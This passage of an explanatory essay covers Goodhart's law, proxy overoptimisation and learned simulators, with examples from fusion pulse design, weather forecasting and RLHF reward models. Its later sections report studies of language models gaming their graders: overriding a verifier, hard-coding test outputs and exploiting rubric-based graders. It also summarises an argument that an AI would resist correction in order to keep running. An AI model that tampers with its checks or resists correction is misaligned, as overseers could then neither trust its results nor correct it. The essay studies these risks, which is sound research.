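$$\Big|\;\|S(l)-m\|-\|T(l)-m\|\;\Big|\;\le\;\|S(l)-T(l)\|.$$

The left side is the difference between how far the pulse appears to be from the target and how far it really is. The right side is the imitating network's error for that pulse. If the network predicts exactly the desired yield of 100 and its error is at most 1.4, the true yield is between 98.6 and 101.4. If its error could be as large as 30, the true yield could be between 70 and 130. An average error of 1.4 per cent on test pulses does not rule out an error of 30 on this one, because the generator may produce a pulse unlike any in the test.

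The researchers did not observe this failure in their main results. They penalised generated pulses that differed from known ones or used too much energy. Without the first penalty, the generator failed to learn physically viable pulses. They then asked for 10 per cent more yield from 60 pulses that already performed well, and kept each new pulse similar in shape to the original. In LILAC, the new pulses yielded 17.74 per cent more on average, and 86 per cent of them beat the target. All of them had been selected for a predicted gain of at least 10 per cent, so the imitating network overestimated the yield of those that fell short.

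One of their checks is weaker than it looks. They report only a modest correlation, 0.35, between a pulse's distance from the training data and its "surrogate error", which they define as the distance between the imitating network's prediction and the desired result, $\|S(l)-m\|$. A pulse that exploited the network would score low on this measure, because the network would wrongly predict success. The LILAC runs are much better evidence. In a separate test, the generated pulses missed their targets by 2.07 per cent in LILAC and by 1.93 per cent according to the network.

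The two studies are consistent. A search through a learned simulator is reliable if, everywhere the search goes, the simulator's error stays small relative to the real differences between designs. Allen and colleagues' designs could differ greatly from the training scenes because the local physics remained familiar. The fusion researchers had less reason to expect their simulator to stay accurate far from known pulses, since small changes in a pulse can have large effects, and they kept their search close to those pulses. That restriction makes the search less likely to exploit the simulator's errors but may also exclude better designs.

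A low error on ordinary test designs cannot establish this condition, because the designs that matter are the ones the search selects. Running those designs in the original solver tests the condition directly, and takes little compute when there are only 60 of them. The solver's results may still differ from a real implosion. LILAC simulates the implosion in one dimension, and nobody has yet fired one of the new pulses at a real pellet.

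## Goodhart's law: when more optimisation makes the goal worse

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, generally worst for the measures chosen as targets. That year, at a conference in Sydney, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The usual reference is Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*. In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The better-known wording comes from Strathern (1997), *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropologist's study of audits in British universities: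 "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Both versions describe a measure that becomes less informative. Overoptimisation is the stronger claim that the goal itself gets worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) separates a weak law, under which optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal takes extreme values.

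### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal. Three have clear examples in forecasting.

The regressional mechanism is selection for lucky errors. If a proxy equals the goal plus some error, the options with the highest scores tend to have both a good goal value and an error in their favour, so their scores overstate how good they are. This happens to an engineer who picks the lowest predicted drag among 1,000 equally good wings, and to a developer who trains several emulators, keeps the one with the best validation score and then quotes that score as its accuracy. Manheim and Garrabrant write that no choice of measure can avoid the effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, calls it the easiest of the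 four mechanisms to beat, saying "just use Bayes". These statements are compatible because the overstatement will always be there, but someone who knows the typical size of the errors can predict it and lower the winner's score to correct for it.

In the extremal mechanism, optimisation reaches conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. A search through a learned simulator carries the same risk when it reaches designs unlike any in the training data. The fusion researchers therefore penalised laser pulses that differed from known ones.

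In the causal mechanism, an intervention improves the proxy by some means other than improving the goal, or changes the relationship between them. A forecast that contains more information about the weather usually has a lower RMSE, but shrinking a forecast also lowers RMSE and adds no information. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speed to place windmills and builds so many that they slow the wind.

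The adversarial mechanism requires another agent with different aims. The standard example is a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them. The forecasting models don't fit this mechanism, because the weather does not respond to forecast scores and a network cannot alter the reanalysis its developer uses to grade it. The people who publish the models could fit it, since a researcher who benefits from reporting a large speed-up has a reason to choose a slow baseline. McGreivy and Hakim's count of weak baselines is consistent with that, but it does not show that anyone chose one on purpose.

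### What a high score is worth

The regressional case is simple enough to work out. Let $V$ be the value of an option for the goal, $X$ an independent error, and $U=V+X$ the proxy score. If $V$ and $X$ both average zero and follow normal distributions, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=u\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Var}(X)},$$

a rule that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive in a slightly more general form. When both variances are one, half of any score is error on average, so an option that scores 4 is worth 2. If the error had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the same score would be worth only 0.8.

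A higher score still indicates a better option in both cases. The best of 1,000 options by proxy will score about 4.6 and be worth about 2.3, compared with 3.2 if the choice were made on $V$ directly. Selecting on a noisy proxy therefore loses some of the available value, but more selection always helps.

That stops being true if the error has heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential. The last column of this table replaces the normal error with a Cauchy distribution of similar width, which has very heavy tails:

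| Proxy score | Expected value, normal error | Expected value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.02 |

A score of 10 could come from a goal value near 10, which essentially never occurs under a normal distribution, or from an error near 10, which is not very unusual under a Cauchy one. Almost all high scorers are therefore ordinary options with huge errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this in general. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, the expected goal value among options scoring above a threshold falls back to its average across all options as the threshold rises. If instead the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal value grows without bound.

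In the heavy-tailed column, the expected value peaks at a score of about 2.5 and then declines as the score rises further, but it never drops below zero, the expected value of an option picked at random. If the error is independent of the goal, selecting all options above a threshold is never worse on average than picking at random, because a better option always has at least as good a chance of passing. Selection can do worse than random only if the error is linked to the goal, for example because a system raises its score by giving up something valuable.

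### Which proxies are safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a goal hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists among the eight possible sets of rooms, so the proxy and the goal are unhackable.

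The guarantee disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, on half of all days, has an average proxy score of 0.5, while one that cleans only the kitchen, every day, scores 0, though the owner gets 0.5 from the first and 1 from the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the goal does, or if the proxy or the goal gives every policy the same value. Keeping only the policies with a high proxy score does not help. But a useful unhackable proxy always exists for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour.

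The theorem shows only that a reversal exists somewhere, and Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The definition covers both proxies that overvalue bad outcomes and proxies that undervalue good ones. A dishwashing robot's proxy therefore counts as hackable because it would give a low score to solving climate change, even though no robot will discover how to do that while learning to wash dishes.

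*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) gives a looser definition that is closer to what a developer would worry about. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the goal under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy with the best proxy score does worse on the goal than the reference policy does. Applied to forecasting, this definition makes squared error hackable when the goal is realistic storm strength and the reference is a physics-based forecast, because the conditional mean, which minimises squared error, has weaker storms than the physics-based forecast.

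### When to stop

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked directly for this rise and fall in the true reward. They generated small artificial decision problems, such as walks across a grid or through a branching tree, and gave each a random true reward. They made the proxies by blending the true reward with a second random one, then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That share depends on how they mixed the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often real systems would behave this way, but the experiments show that the pattern can occur without a neural network or an adversary.

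Their geometric explanation describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a shape with flat sides, and each reward increases fastest in a particular direction. For example, a walker inside such a shape might want to get as far north as possible but follow a proxy that points north-east. At first, each step north-east also takes the walker north. Then the walker meets a wall that runs 20 degrees south of east. Following the wall still raises the proxy, by 0.42 per step instead of 1, but each step now takes the walker 0.34 of a step south.

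The walker can use the drop in the proxy's rate of gain as a warning. If the goal lies at most an angle $\theta$ away from the proxy, Karwowski and colleagues prove that stopping is safe once the gain per unit of distance falls below $\sin\theta$ times its maximum. For 45 degrees the limit is 0.71, so the walker stops at the wall. But a goal due east would also be 45 degrees from the proxy, and for that goal the wall would have been an excellent route. The rule is cautious because it has to protect against every goal within the angle. It prevented the true reward from falling in all the experiments, but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of that reward on average, depending on the type of problem.

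It also needs a value for $\theta$, and the guarantee fails if the real angle is larger than the developer assumes. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from occasional expensive evaluations of the true reward, such as expert judgement. This is possible only where someone can recognise a good result.

### The reward-model experiments of 2022

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how real quality changes as that score rises, but collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled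 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

They optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Both methods raised the gold score at first and later lowered it, while the proxy score went on rising. The gold score followed simple curves,

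$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. In the first formula the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per question and then tested it with 60,000, so its success there was a real prediction.

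Larger proxy models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score and slowed the decline after it, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Making the language model larger hardly changed where the peak came. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier.

Gao and colleagues also relate the curves to the four mechanisms. Under the normal model, regressional error alone would make the gold score rise steadily with the proxy score, so something else must cause the decline. They expect the cause to be mainly extremal. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. They did not expect adversarial effects, because the GPT-3 models they used were too weak to manipulate a reward model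 deliberately, which can't safely be assumed of current models.

The main limitation is that the experiment used a model in place of people. It measures the gap between one reward model and another of the same architecture, and the two may share mistakes that people would not make. It also leaves out the gap between what people choose and what they want. In an earlier experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball.

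Kwa and colleagues later asked whether the KL penalty could fail completely. Suppose a language model gives a certain bizarre answer once in a million times, and training raises that to once in a thousand. The KL divergence is only about 0.006. If the reward model wrongly rates the answer 10,000 points above normal, the average score rises by 10 while almost every answer stays the same. Such answers exist when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two public reward models. Using the highest-scoring text they could find by direct search 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. This is reassuring about those two models, but the favourable half of the theory also assumes that error is independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate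 that assumption.

### Language models trained against tests and graders

Developers now often train language models on tasks where a program checks the answer, for instance by running tests on code. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured how often models exploit the check instead of solving the task. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model specialised in programming, the rate rose from 0.04 before training to 0.41 afterwards. In training, the models learned to override the program that verified their answers. On HumanEval, a different set of programming problems, they wrote the expected outputs of the visible tests into the code. This change of method suggests that they had learned something more general than one trick, though it is unclear how general.

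*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks and found far more exploitation in the one trained with this type of reinforcement learning. The before-and-after measurements are better evidence about cause, because the two DeepSeek models may differ in other ways.

Hidden tests can stop a model from raising its benchmark score by exploiting the visible ones. *X-Coder* (2026) examined 700 solutions by a model trained on synthetic programming tasks. Sixty of them, or 8.6 per cent, contained a hack, usually memorised sample outputs. Of those 60, 59 failed every hidden test, and the other also contained a correct program. Hidden tests are less useful when the task is unclear. In *EvilGenie* (2025), three models hard-coded test cases in at most 2.1 per cent of clearly stated problems, but in 22 to 44 per cent of ambiguous ones,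 where the tests reject some answers that fit the problem statement. The study also found that more capable reasoning models from Anthropic hacked less, but could not rule out that they hacked on harder tasks instead.

No program can check open-ended writing, so developers write a rubric, a list of criteria for each question, and have another language model grade the answer against it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern as Gao and colleagues. The score from the cheap grader used in training kept improving, while the score from a grader that cost twenty times as much rose, peaked and declined. The researchers argue that if the cheap grader were merely biased, the better grader's curve would have shifted by a constant, not turned downwards. This rules out a fixed bias, but a bias in favour of some style could produce the decline as the model adopts more of that style. That would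 be a form of hacking.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the grader's score as true quality, plus a bias that depends on the answer, plus random noise. A model can learn to exploit a bias towards long or flattering answers because it is repeatable, but it can't learn to produce noise that differs from one grading to the next. The simple case of goal plus independent error leaves out the bias term.

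These scores also have a maximum, so the theorem about heavy tails cannot apply to them directly. The maximum rules out extremely large rewards, but a program that overwrites its tests can still get the same full marks as one that works.

The better graders are usually language models as well. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three models from different companies and counts a criterion as met only when all three agree that it is. The panel's members match human graders about as well as human graders match each other, but the study treats the panel as a stronger reference rather than as ground truth. The evidence for a real decline in quality is better than it was in 2022, but much of it still depends on one model judging another.

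### How far the analogy goes

Weather forecasts blur for a different reason. The optimum of squared error is wrong from the start of training, so squared error never changes from a good proxy into a bad one. That optimum can be derived on paper, and the derivation suggests training on a score such as the CRPS instead.

No comparable derivation exists for a helpful answer or a well-designed program. A meteorologist can define the power spectrum of the wind and compute it from any forecast. A rubric for medical answers is an attempt to list what experts value, and nobody can say in advance what the highest-scoring answer will look like. Remedies for rubrics are therefore less direct. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each step so that the training target never repeats, and *RubricArmor* (2026) is designed to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. Both may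 reduce hacking, but there is no proof for either that the new optimum is the right one.

A language model's actions can also affect the system that grades it. The coding models in *Countdown-Code* could override their verifier, whereas a network that only outputs tomorrow's temperatures cannot change how it is scored. Calling blurring "gaming" RMSE would hide this difference. The network blurs its forecasts because that minimises the loss it was trained on, and the mistake was its developers' choice of loss.

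The forecasting cases that look most like reward-model overoptimisation involve feedback. Further training eventually worsened both ACE2.5's long simulations and Lambert and colleagues' cart-pole control. In both, the model's outputs help determine its later inputs, so training changes the conditions under which the proxy has to work. A search for designs also changes those conditions, because it chooses which inputs the simulator receives. These cases are better models than blurring for the risks of reward-trained systems, although none includes anything that could tamper with a grade.

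### An argument for limiting optimisation

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that Goodhart's law makes a principled limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI necessary. Training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, they say, because the network has limited capacity, the data are finite and the search stops early. The objective is also an imperfect statement of what developers want. Unless someone can characterise these gaps mathematically, nobody can tell in advance whether they will become harmful under strong optimisation, or at what point. In their view, the harm from general-purpose AI would be an irreversible loss of control, since a system that acts in the world will do better on almost any objective if it keeps running and resists correction.

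The first premise is correct, and learned forecasters illustrate it. But falling short of the objective is not harmful in itself. A ten-day GraphCast forecast may be sharper than the forecast that minimises squared error, which is an improvement for a user who wants realistic storms. Whether a gap matters depends on its direction, which cannot be inferred from the fact that gaps exist.

Maier and colleagues also hold that the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default, but the evidence for this is thinner. The true reward fell in about a fifth of Karwowski and colleagues' artificial problems. In the theorems, whether the outcome is good or bad depends on the tails of the distributions and on how the error relates to the goal. Recent work, such as *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), tries to drop the assumption that error and goal are independent. Several experiments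 on reward models and graders did find a decline, so the concern is reasonable for language models, but there are too few of them to establish that decline is the default.

Maier and colleagues' claim about the breaking point is partly wrong. Gao and colleagues could predict the peak of the gold score for proxies of different sizes, and Karwowski and colleagues can stop optimising before the peak if they know how far the proxy may be from the goal. *SimHack* (2026) aims to predict, before training starts, when detectable hacking will begin, using step-by-step records of language models learning to code under dozens of settings. All three approaches depend on someone being able to measure the goal, or at least to detect the hack, so the claim still holds for a goal that nobody can measure.

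Even without predicting the decline, developers can watch for it and go back to an earlier version, much as the ACE2.5 team did by stopping training early. This works because a bad climate simulation harms nobody during testing. Maier and colleagues' case rests on irreversible failures, and the experiments on forecasters and small language models offer no evidence about how likely those are. A limit on optimisation would also need a unit of measurement. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning use very different amounts of KL divergence to reach the same gold score, and they conclude that KL divergence cannot be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

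Philosophers make the more basic reply that proxies are often all we have. Neth does not defend maximising proxies in *Against Proxy Optimization*, but he grants that they let people make decisions when the true values are too complicated to measure. He asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes. A well-known theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell shows that if a proxy ignores some features of the world and resources are limited, maximising it drives every ignored feature to its lowest possible level. They also argue that, under a further condition, the true value must eventually fall, but Neth points out that this happens only if those lowest levels are low enough.

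In his example, true value is happiness ($x$) plus beauty ($y$), and the proxy counts only happiness. Limited resources require $2^x+2^y\le 20$, and neither $x$ nor $y$ can be negative. Maximising the proxy gives happiness of about 4.25 and no beauty. This reduces true value from 6 to about 4.25 for someone who started with 3 of each, but raises it slightly, from 4, for someone who started with 2 of each.

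In the second case, stopping early can be much better than maximising happiness. Suppose the search raises happiness first and gives up beauty only when resources run out. It reaches 4 of happiness and 2 of beauty, a total of 6, then trades all the beauty for another quarter-point of happiness, which lowers the total to 4.25. That is still better than the start. Neth's example therefore refutes the claim that maximising a proxy must leave people worse off than they were, but it does not show that maximising is a good way to use a proxy. Maier and colleagues largely agree with Neth on that point.

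His point about lowest levels does help explain why blurring has been a manageable problem. The variation that squared error removes from a forecast can't go below zero. A fully smoothed forecast is the long-term average for that day, which is uninformative but hardly dangerous to someone who knows what it is. A system that can spend money or change its own tests affects many more things that its score leaves out, and some of those can get much worse.
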